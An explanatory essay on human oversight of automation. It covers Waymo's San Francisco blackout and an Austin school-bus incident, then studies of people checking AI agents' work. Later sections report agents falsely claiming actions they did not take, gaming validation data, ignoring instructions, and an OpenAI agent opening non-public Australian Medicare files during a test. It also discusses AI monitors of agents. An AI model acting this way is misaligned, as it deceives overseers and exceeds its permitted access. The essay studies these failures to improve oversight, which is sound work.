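On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm.

The cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from an assistant that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, according to its first account of the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

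The city replied to Waymo's filing two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also submitted on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency dispatchers. The table combines the two accounts, with approximate times where the filings give only approximate ones.

| Time | Waymo's account | The city's account |
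|---|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals fail, and the cars cross them without notable trouble | |
| 2:20 pm | | The first firefighters reach the substation behind the outage, where they have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 | Some cars start returning to their depots because Waymo's own buildings have lost power | Dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for emergency services |
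| 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down | |
| 5:14 | | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:32 | | A building fire breaks out near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 | | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo car blocking Grant Avenue, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service and hurries to park or recall its cars | A second call asks when someone will move the car blocking the ambulance |
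| 6:00 to 8:00 | | The city receives more reports about robotaxis than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. He had done the same during an emergency the previous June, when five calls to the hotline had brought no effective response.

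The city counted 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stopped Waymo car blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, and one of the blocked vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes.

### What the 1,593 stops mean

During those 11 hours, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. California's definition covers stops in which a car "cannot proceed" without outside help, but Waymo says each stop would have to be reviewed by hand to be certain that the help was necessary. The total may include cars stuck in ordinary congestion or behind another vehicle. More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so at most about 64 ended with someone retrieving the car, and some of those cars had parked out of the way.

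Waymo also said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had been at dark signals, most crossings would have gone ahead without a long wait.

But the total does not show how long the stops lasted. A car that waited two minutes and a car that held up an ambulance for half an hour each count once. The city could not check the durations or locations because Waymo treats the detailed data as confidential.

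Waymo and the city both had an interest in the outcome, since the commission was considering new rules for robotaxis. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety issue for it to address, while the city wanted compulsory emergency plans. Still, the city acknowledged that its records could not give a complete picture and that it was hard to separate the effects of stranded cars from those of the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40 percent that day, and most had nothing to do with robotaxis.

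Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, but the city documented at least four incidents in which they did so. The car at the substation and the first hotline calls came well before the surge in requests, so the assistants' overload cannot explain everything that went wrong.

### How the queue grows

The number of assistants needed to keep up is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each answer takes. If fewer are on duty, unanswered requests pile up, and a system that normally answers in seconds can leave cars standing for minutes.

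The figures in this example are invented. A city has 800 robotaxis and 20 assistants, and each answer takes half a minute, so the assistants can handle 40 requests a minute.

| Situation | Requests per minute | Minutes per answer | Assistants needed | Result with 20 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 24 | 0.5 | 12 | They keep up |
| Blackout | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | The backlog grows by 20 a minute at first |
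| Blackout, with harder questions | 60 | 1 | 60 | The backlog grows by 40 a minute at first |
| Blackout, with cars that ask half as often | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | They keep up |

In the simple blackout, about 80 cars would be waiting after five minutes, and a new request would take about two minutes to reach an assistant. A car that waited that long would meet California's threshold for a reportable stop, though nothing was wrong with the car or the assistant.

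The backlog would level off at about 267 cars, a third of the fleet, because a waiting car does not send new requests. The 533 cars still moving would send 40 requests a minute, which is what the assistants can handle. Many of the waiting cars would be standing still at junctions.

Real queues are more complicated than this calculation. Waymo's cars often resolve a question themselves while they wait, which shortens the queue. But assistants may answer only the types of request they are certified for, so fewer than 70 may be available for any one question. Waymo has not published the rates needed to do this calculation for 20 December.

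### Why a shared cause defeats the staffing plan

On an ordinary evening in the invented city, the 20 assistants receive 24 requests a minute. If the requests arise independently, because one car meets odd cones while another finds a lorry unloading, only about 2 percent of them will come when all the assistants are busy. Under standard queueing assumptions, those requests will wait about four seconds on average. A manager who saw months of these figures would have good reason to think he had staff to spare.

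If requests were independent, the cars would need 30 assistants at once roughly 0.001% of the time. A blackout makes this happen immediately, because every car in the area has the same problem at the same time. The months of good figures contain almost no information about that risk.

Waymo told Markey that it uses records of requests by city and time of day, together with projected trips and mileage, to ensure adequate staffing. This should work well for the daily rise and fall in demand, but it can't predict the load from an event unlike any in the records.

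Growth can make this worse. If the invented fleet were ten times as large, independent requests would average out better, and about 143 assistants would keep the chance of a delay at 2 percent, rather than 200. A company could reasonably employ only that many. But a blackout across the whole fleet would then require 300 assistants, more than twice the number on duty, compared with one and a half times the number on duty in the smaller fleet.

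The best reply is that a large fleet is spread over many places. Waymo operates in 15 American cities and its assistants can serve cars in any of them, so a power failure in one city should affect a smaller share of the fleet as the company expands. This protects the fleet against local causes but not against a fault in software that all the cars share, and robotaxis tend to make the same mistake together. Potter (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered the same closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026.

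The Royal Majesty's alarms failed for a related reason, because checks that appeared independent shared one source of error. In San Francisco, the assistants were supposed to back up each car separately, but one power failure required all those backups at once.

### Feedback about the fleet

Each waiting car was highly observable in a narrow sense. It had flagged its uncertainty, and an assistant who connected to it could see the junction and the dark traffic lights. But Waymo's staff seem to have lacked a prompt signal that hundreds of cars were sending the same query.

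Waymo's own fixes are the best evidence for this. The company told the commission that it had added internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which would let it respond more quickly. It said it had also created a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that the software in cars there can account for the dark signals and send fewer requests.

The alert gives the supervisors feedback they lacked before. The regional marking improves directability, because one instruction can now reach every car in the area. Without it, staff could either answer the cars one at a time or, more drastically, suspend the service. In the invented example, marking the region would correspond to the last row of the table, where the cars request help half as often and the 20 assistants keep up.

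Waymo knew about the blackout, since its own buildings had lost power by about 3 pm. It apparently did not foresee how the blackout would affect the queue of requests, perhaps because the cars had coped for the first five hours. Waymo did not explain in its filing why the requests surged at 5 pm. It suspended the service about 55 minutes later, by which time a dispatcher had already spent ten minutes on hold about a car in the way of a fire crew.

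An alert for dark traffic signals might not help when something else causes many cars to request assistance at once. Norman made the same criticism of cockpit monitors that check for one known fault. An alarm based on the length of the queue would be more general, since it would go off whatever the reason for the requests. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are in real time and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary. Waymo may do something similar, but its filing describes only the alert for dark signals.

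This case partly supports giving the cars more autonomy. They could already cross a dark junction, and the jam arose because they stopped to request confirmation from a person. Fewer requests would have meant a shorter queue. Waymo drew the same conclusion and said it was changing the checks so that its cars would cross "more decisively". Whether this makes the streets safer depends on how often an assistant used to tell a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone, and neither filing gives that figure.

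The car's behaviour when no answer comes also matters. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that, as a safety requirement, a truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds (Aurora, 2026). Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose their connection, but on 20 December some were still connected and waited at the junction for an assistant who was busy with other cars. Stopping is usually safe for one car, but hundreds of cars stopped in the same part of a city can block fire engines.

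### A wrong answer in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a second case, which occurred on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026 and involved no queue.

A school bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged signs that swing out from the side of a bus, were extended, so Texas law required drivers to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

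An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo's side of the road before the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

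The NTSB has not said what was on the assistant's screen, how long the assistant looked at it or why the answer was wrong. Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information and whether the assistant had an American driving licence. Neither is likely to explain the wrong answer. Waymo says the one-way delay for its American centres is typically 150 milliseconds, which would hardly matter with a stationary bus, although the delay could have been longer that morning. The licence question arises mainly for assistants in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan.

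The event reverses the roles in Layton and colleagues' experiment, because in Austin the machine had already taken the right action and a person's advice led it to take the wrong one.

### Can a car reject bad advice?

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office thought the Austin event cast doubt on this. The doubt is justified, but more for some kinds of advice than for others.

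If a remote assistant proposes a path through a cyclist, the car can reject it, because the car's own sensors provide independent evidence about whether the path is clear. Waymo's letter describes a similar case, in which a car waited for a bicycle to pass before following a suggested path.

A question about the meaning of a scene is different. The car presumably asked about the bus because its software was uncertain of the answer, which would have left it little basis for rejecting the assistant's answer. Waymo says its cars sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed, so the software may already have had a confident answer. Either way, the safeguard did not work here, and it will generally be weakest on the questions for which the car most needs help.

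If the assistant wrongly says that the bus is loading, the car loses a minute, whereas the opposite mistake may send it past children. A designer could reasonably let one person keep the car waiting but require stronger evidence before it moves, such as a second assistant's agreement or a fresh look at the stop arms. This would lengthen the queues, which is tolerable for a rare question about school buses but would have been disastrous for questions about dark signals in San Francisco.

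### After the software update

The Austin event was one of a series that the wrong answer does not fully explain. By 24 November 2025, the Austin school district had documented Waymo cars passing stopped school buses 19 times. The district asked the company to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator.

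In December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus moved off before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. All the affected cars had the new software by the time of the recall, so the event of 12 January happened after the repair.

NHTSA said on 9 November 2026 that it was examining whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents under review occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Eight months without a citation is encouraging if the cars still meet buses as often as before and the buses still carry cameras. But a citation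 requires somebody to record and pursue a violation, so the lack of citations is weaker evidence than a record of how the cars behaved at every stopped bus.

Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that the NTSB is investigating separately. In March the NTSB said it was still working to determine the probable cause.

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally too. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were ordinary passenger cars, and unlike the Waymo, none of them stopped first. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey that put illegal passes in the United States at about 39.3 million in a year. These figures don't show whether Waymo's cars obey the law better or worse than people do, because they don't include how many stopped buses each group meets.

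### Crash rates

Waymo's main answer to its critics is its crash record. It told Markey that in its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars were in 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Potter reported that by November 2026 the company was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

Waymo made these comparisons itself, but outsiders can check part of the evidence because the company sends its crash reports to NHTSA with the descriptions unredacted. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times independently analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road. This is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't test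 the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, because it compares Waymo with its own past.

If that claim is even roughly right, a city that banned the cars because of the blackout could well end up with more injuries. The strongest argument for robotaxis is that they can avoid crashes that people cause through fatigue, drink or inattention, and neither the blackout nor the school bus incident affects that argument much.

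But a crash rate leaves out most of what went wrong in these two cases. It does not include the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late or the car that passed the school bus, because neither hit anything. It also leaves out the problems in the construction zones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the recent incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and paused its freeway rides in other states too.

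The record also reflects the joint performance of the cars and their remote assistants, as the airliners' record did for planes and crews. The assistants normally answered in seconds, so it gives little information about how the service performs when none of them is free. San Francisco asked the commission to make the number, length and location of stops public, which would let outsiders calculate a rate for that kind of failure too.

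## People checking the work of AI agents

Waymo's remote assistants answer a question while the car waits, but people who use AI agents more often receive a finished piece of work. An AI agent is a program that carries out many steps, using software tools, to reach a goal a person has set. It is built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Someone might ask an agent to compare ticket prices or write part of a program, then do something else for 20 minutes before looking at the result.

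People checking an AI agent's work have advantages that the crew of flight 302 did not. They can usually take as long as they like, and they have a written record of what the agent did. Checking can still be hard, because lack of time or information is not the only reason supervisors fail.

### From the request to the result

Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a web browser, run code and handle files, shows its user more than most machines described so far. The user types a request, and the agent proposes a plan that the user can edit. As the agent works, a column of text lists each action and the reason for it, next to a live view of the browser and a series of stored screenshots. This list is an action trace, a record of an agent's steps for the person checking its work. The user can collapse groups of actions into short summaries. The answer appears at the end.

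The agent is also fairly directable. The user can take over the browser at any point, and the agent asks for approval before it does anything irreversible.

Each of these layers is shorter than the one beneath it. The browser shows whole web pages, the trace describes what the agent did on them, the summary describes what a group of actions achieved, and the final answer may be one sentence. An assumption can be lost at any of these steps.

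### An unticked box

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to use Magentic-UI to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family has two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and plans to visit four times in a year.

The aquarium has separate prices for Washington State residents, and a buyer has to tick a box to claim them. The request leaves out where the family lives. The table shows what could happen next, with invented prices and free entry for the two-year-old.

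| Layer | What the user could read there |
|---|---|
| Browser | A ticket page with the residency box unticked, showing $40 for an adult and $30 for a child |
| Action trace | The agent opened the ticket page and found prices of $40 and $30 |
| Summary | The agent collected the daily ticket prices |
| Final answer | Four visits cost $440 and annual passes cost $250, so the family would save $190 |

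Suppose the family lives in Seattle and would pay $30 for an adult and $20 for a child. Four visits would cost $320, so the passes would save them $70, not $190.

The agent reports the prices on the page correctly and its arithmetic is right, but its calculation assumes that the family is from out of state. The only sign of this assumption is a box it left empty on a web page. A trace lists only actions, so it does not show the empty box or the assumption. A careful user who checked every sum in the final answer would find nothing wrong.

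The real agent consistently made this assumption for the aquarium. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington. Its assumption about where the family lived apparently depended on the website's layout.

### Small errors in a long trace

The first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew about agents but had not used the one in the study. Each participant ran three tasks at the same time, because people tend to do other things while they wait for a slow agent.

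Participants working with the agent got 1 of 9 attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 when collecting tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 when comparing aquarium tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. Only two people in the study noticed the assumption about residency. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

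In the failed pizza order, the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. Others noticed a warning sign but carried on. One saw that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website, which he thought defeated the purpose, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

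The researchers chose tasks that sometimes made the agent fail, so these results do not show how often people would get wrong answers in everyday use. Not every error came from poor checking. The two people who noticed the residency problem asked the agent for resident prices, but it failed to supply them.

### A clearer view and more confidence

The researchers then tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished task, all prepared by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written summary linked each claim to a screenshot. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met and the agent's assumptions listed below.

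Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, judged whether the agent's answers were right. They caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked summary and 15 of 23 with the specification. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows a sensible series of steps but not whether each step found the right thing.

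Each design had its own set of tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. The specification also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the other two.

In the last study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, so that clicking on an assumption showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the redesigned view. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages and averages.

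| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned view |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People using the redesigned view caught errors about 40 seconds faster than people using the ordinary trace, but they caught no more of them. Their two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that the other group had rejected. When they missed an error, they were more confident than the other group that the answer was right.

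One likely reason is that the checklist showed a green tick for every requirement the agent claimed in its trace to have met, even when the claim was false. The checklist looked like a separate check but relied on the agent's own account. This was a false redundancy like the one on the Royal Majesty.

With only 12 participants, none of these effects is certain. The estimated time saving is compatible with no saving, and the accuracy estimate is compatible with a large improvement. The rise in misplaced confidence is slightly better supported. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new view. Some said they would not do this in everyday life.

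Earlier reviews of transparency were more encouraging, and this study does not refute them. Participants in the second study praised the list of assumptions, and such a list could have revealed the unticked box. But a list helps only with the assumptions it includes, and people compiled this one by hand.

### Code that passed its tests

Programmers can check an agent's work by running the code, which is better than reading about it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers do this.

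Each of 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code contained a defect that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the supplied tests. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

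One task was to add up a club member's bill from approved charges, cancelled charges and refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds. If a member had been charged $20 and then refunded $20, the bill should have been zero, but the code gave $20. A programmer who tested that case would have found the defect. Rerunning the supplied example or carefully testing cancelled charges would not have revealed it.

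The researchers measured oversight by asking participants to rate their confidence and how thoroughly they had checked, recording what participants did, and noting whether participants fixed the defect. The table covers the 71 silent-defect tasks that had a usable result.

| What the programmer did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk that came from the task's own requirements | 40 |
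| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect, including two cases found in other ways | 28 |

Almost everyone did some extra checking, so laziness does not explain the 43 failures. The most common failure was to run a general check, such as asking the agent to review its own code, instead of thinking about what might be wrong with that particular program. In five tasks, the programmer produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant.

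This makes oversight hard to measure from outside. Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their pulse, but neither these measurements nor mouse movements and typing speed reliably predicted whether they would fix a defect. In the successful cases, people spent 62 percent of the time not typing, compared with 43 percent in the others, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by their activity could easily reward the wrong ones, and Bainbridge's doubts about operators' logs apply here too.

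Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they did not (5.8 minutes). Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more errors.

### Whether people noticed their checking lapse

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. Some had done so on purpose. They checked less when a task mattered little, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had done well so far, and one person described this as a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others had not noticed at the time. One realised only when the AI cited an article that did not exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

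The experiment supports both descriptions. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. But they rated their thoroughness lower in those tasks (3.5) than in tasks where they fixed the defect (4.1). They seem to have had some sense that they had checked less, without concluding that the code might be wrong. However, they gave these ratings after finishing, and finding a defect may itself make a person feel thorough.

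A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came directly after a task with failed tests, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. This group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one.

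Showing participants how their solutions had performed helped more. The researchers did this after three tasks, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28 percent to 51 percent, while their confidence hardly changed. Participants were no more likely than before to make extra checks, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing better checks and understanding what those checks showed, though practice may explain part of it.

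More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The difference by programming skill fits Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need the skills of the job they no longer do, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

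The researchers planted the defects and chose the tasks, and success ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. The overall figure of 39 percent therefore does not indicate how many of an agent's real mistakes a programmer would catch. The tasks were also short and had no consequences, and one participant said he would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

### Failures that users expect to miss

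Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for problems that people had encountered in their own work. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to find those in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They excluded complaints that an agent lacked the ability to do something.

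The researchers found 4,367 such posts describing 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 categories. The most common failure, at 15 percent, was continuing to run without making progress. Ignoring an explicit instruction made up 13 percent. In another 10 percent, the agent gave a false account of its own actions. One user found that an agent had missed one of the 15 files it reported updating.

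Users can only complain about failures they notice, so these posts will underrepresent silent failures. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users. Only 36 described a specific failure when asked to recall one from their own experience. Next, each person read short scenarios for five of the categories and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally thought the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice. They rated getting round a security control and exposing private information as the most serious, and needless requests for permission as among the least serious.

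These ratings reflect what people expect, not what they actually detect. The link might also partly run the other way, as a failure may seem worse when people imagine it going unnoticed. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. That could be reassuring, or it could mean that the people who noticed the failure had met an obvious version of it.

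### Choices the agent does not mention

Some of an agent's choices may be reasonable but still matter enough for the user to want a say. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset. This is common practice, but it can change which population the results describe.

The researchers tested whether another AI could find such choices and bring them to the user. Their benchmark, a standard set of test problems, has three parts, each with 100 examples from software engineering. In one part, they deleted requirements from a task's documents, and the AI monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the documents no longer mentioned. In another, they changed a program's behaviour in ways that its existing tests did not detect. The third part used records of real people working with coding agents. Each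 record stopped just before the user objected to a choice, and the monitor had to identify that choice.

On the test's 100 real sessions, eight language models identified at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 percent of cases. When the researchers organised the same material into a graph linking each request to the agent's actions and replies, every model improved, and the range rose to between 37 and 61 percent.

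The monitors did worse on longer records. For three of the models, the average success rate fell from 67 percent on the shortest third of the real sessions to 42 percent on the longest third. People need the most help with these long tasks.

The researchers also tried their method on five research tasks based on real problems. In one, an agent reported that it had successfully checked its connection to an online service, but it had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. In another, it reported an apparent improvement after training on samples derived from the validation data, which were meant for checking the results. The agent disclosed these problems to the user only when the reviews were added. Because the five cases were selected, they show that the method can work but don't establish how often it would.

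Human reviewers checked the benchmark's reference answers, but the researchers did not test people using the monitors, so the scores are not evidence that people would make better decisions with a monitor's help. A user would also need to know when to doubt the monitor. In the talk *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) warned that people who monitor "automation that is monitoring automation" need new kinds of observability. He applied lessons from a re-analysis of 18 aviation accidents and incidents, in which one automated system sometimes hid another's misbehaviour. Bainbridge had raised the same problem with alarms.

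Woods also wanted displays that help people see what software agents will do next. An action trace shows only what the agent has already done, so it may let a user discover a bad choice but not prevent it. Magentic-UI's editable plan does show upcoming steps, but the agent made its assumption about residency on the ticket page, after the user had approved the plan.

### Eighty-four days

A long delay can make even a complete record useless for preventing harm. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines for an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

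According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. The article also reports that the agency informed Australia's signals directorate on 15 September.

The Australian government's own systems also failed to detect the access. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

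OpenAI found the activity while reviewing its models' behaviour for unintended actions. This suggests that the evidence was in its records all along, as it was in the Royal Majesty's log, but that nobody looked for it or recognised it for almost eight weeks.

Better monitoring could have shortened only the first 54 days, because OpenAI already knew about the breach during the other 30. It told ITPro that it had spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts". It then sent its notice to a public mailbox for disclosures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported that emails and texts showed delays in Canberra too. The people who ran the portal could not observe the agent at any point in the 84 days, whatever OpenAI could see.

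The account of how OpenAI found the activity comes from the company itself, and the government's investigation may change it. One incident also does not show how long such discoveries usually take.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) update Bainbridge's reasoning and argue that the problem will grow because "oversight degrades the overseer". They say an agent's users have to pursue their own goals, follow a fast and very long stream of text, and judge requests for approval as an expert would. As the requests keep coming, users begin to approve them without much thought, while their own skills fade from lack of use.

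They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce confident, simplified plans, which would be even harder to check. This could happen even if no developer wants careless users.

Their remedies include having users write down their own views before they see the agent's, which follows the same logic as critiquing systems. They also suggest that organisations plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI. They admit that some of these measures amount to workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them think harder.

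The paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions. The second is that better tools would help. The paper agrees, but notes that people can also rely too much on explanations and that no display eliminates fatigue. The third is that better-aligned AI, meaning AI that more reliably does what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. The paper considers this an assumption about future progress that nobody has yet demonstrated.

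The short-term part of the argument has good support, since people in both sets of user studies missed errors while feeling fairly sure of themselves. The claim about long-term decline has weaker support. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who use AI to do their work, such as writing essays, and doesn't track people's skill at supervising agents over months. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that his skills were "getting rusty", but the participants in their experiment got better at finding defects during the session. A single session is too short to show skills fading, though the improvement suggests that supervisors can get better when they find out what they missed. Ordinary users of agents often never find out.

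### When checking is not worth the effort

Others would reply that checking every step wastes the time agents are supposed to save, and that it becomes more wasteful as agents become more reliable. Dissanayake and colleagues accept this, and say that reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of delegating.

Suppose an agent's work contains a serious error with probability p, a check catches the error with probability d, and an error that gets through costs L. Checking then saves p × d × L on average, so a check is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

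In this invented example, a check takes six minutes, and an error that gets through takes two hours to fix. The check catches 40 percent of errors, which is close to the programmers' result. Checking then saves time only if more than 12.5 percent of the agent's work contains an error, because 0.125 × 0.4 × 120 minutes is six minutes. With a perfect check, the threshold would be 5 percent. If the agent improves until only 2 percent of its work is wrong, the 40 percent check saves time only if errors would take more than 12.5 hours to fix.

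Some evidence suggests that agents are improving in this way. Mittal and colleagues found that failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31 percent of reported failures to 21 percent over about 18 months. These figures are shares of complaints, not failure rates, so the drop could simply reflect more complaints about other problems. Complaints about agents that wasted resources or stopped at the wrong time did rise. The researchers suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users have responded by giving them larger tasks.

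The user studies are also partly out of date. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5, while Sun and colleagues tested the later GPT-5.6. A newer agent might well have asked where the family lived. Neither group measured how often a current agent's finished work is wrong, which the calculation requires.

Greater reliability lowers p, but it may also raise L. Woods argued that more capable software does more damage when it misbehaves, because people give it more authority. If developers fix the most obvious failures first, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, so d will fall. A user could then be right to skip most checks and still be poorly protected against the most serious errors.

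The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues treat a reviewer's attention as scarce, so instead of having people approve every step, they suggest that agents work freely within set limits, present related changes together for review, and stop for approval when the consequences are serious. It is hard to know in advance which choices are serious, because a choice such as leaving a box unticked can have serious consequences without looking as risky as deleting a file.

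Agents could ask more questions about such choices. Participants in the Magentic-UI study liked the agent's clarifying questions and wanted more of them, preferably all at once. Of the Reddit complaints, 276 were about agents that took a consequential step without asking, and 81 were about agents that asked when they should have carried on. People who post complaints are not typical users, but the difference suggests that the agents of 2025 and 2026 could have asked a little more often without annoying users.
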